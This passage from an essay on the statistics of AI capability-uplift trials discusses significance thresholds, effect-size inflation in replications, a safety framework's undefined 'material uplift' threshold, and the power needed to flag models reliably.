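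There are still good arguments for a strict threshold. Somebody has to choose the 20, and a developer with a product to release has an interest in choosing a smaller number. A conventional threshold is arbitrary but harder to adjust afterwards. Kelly and colleagues also point out that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. A loose threshold would let more exaggerated results into the literature, and anyone who planned the next trial around an effect twice its true size would recruit a quarter of the people they needed. Even so, Kelly and colleagues would rather describe evidence as suggestive or strong than sort results into significant and not significant, and they accept looser thresholds for direct replications.

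*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects both approaches, on the grounds that people's aptitude, temperament and motivation vary too much for formal tests. But a standard error accounts for that variation, so researchers should still calculate an interval and either recruit more people to narrow it or accept a wider one.

Researchers need to specify how large an effect matters before they can size a trial to an acceptable error rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" without saying how much uplift is material. Gupta and colleagues specify 10% of the marking scale, but their rule requires the measured gain to reach that threshold. If the true gain is exactly 10%, the measured gain on any one outcome falls short half the time, however many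 people take part. With 63 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the true gain has to be 13 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of measuring at least 10. To flag 95% of models with a true gain of 10 points, a developer would have to act on any measured gain above about 4 points.

The choice of threshold hardly matters for checking a screen, because the check uses each trial's estimate and standard error. In the earlier example with 3,000 assisted participants, testing 50 models with 60 people each gave 71% power to tell a good screen from a mediocre one. But a comparison between any two of those models could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the typical gap between them.
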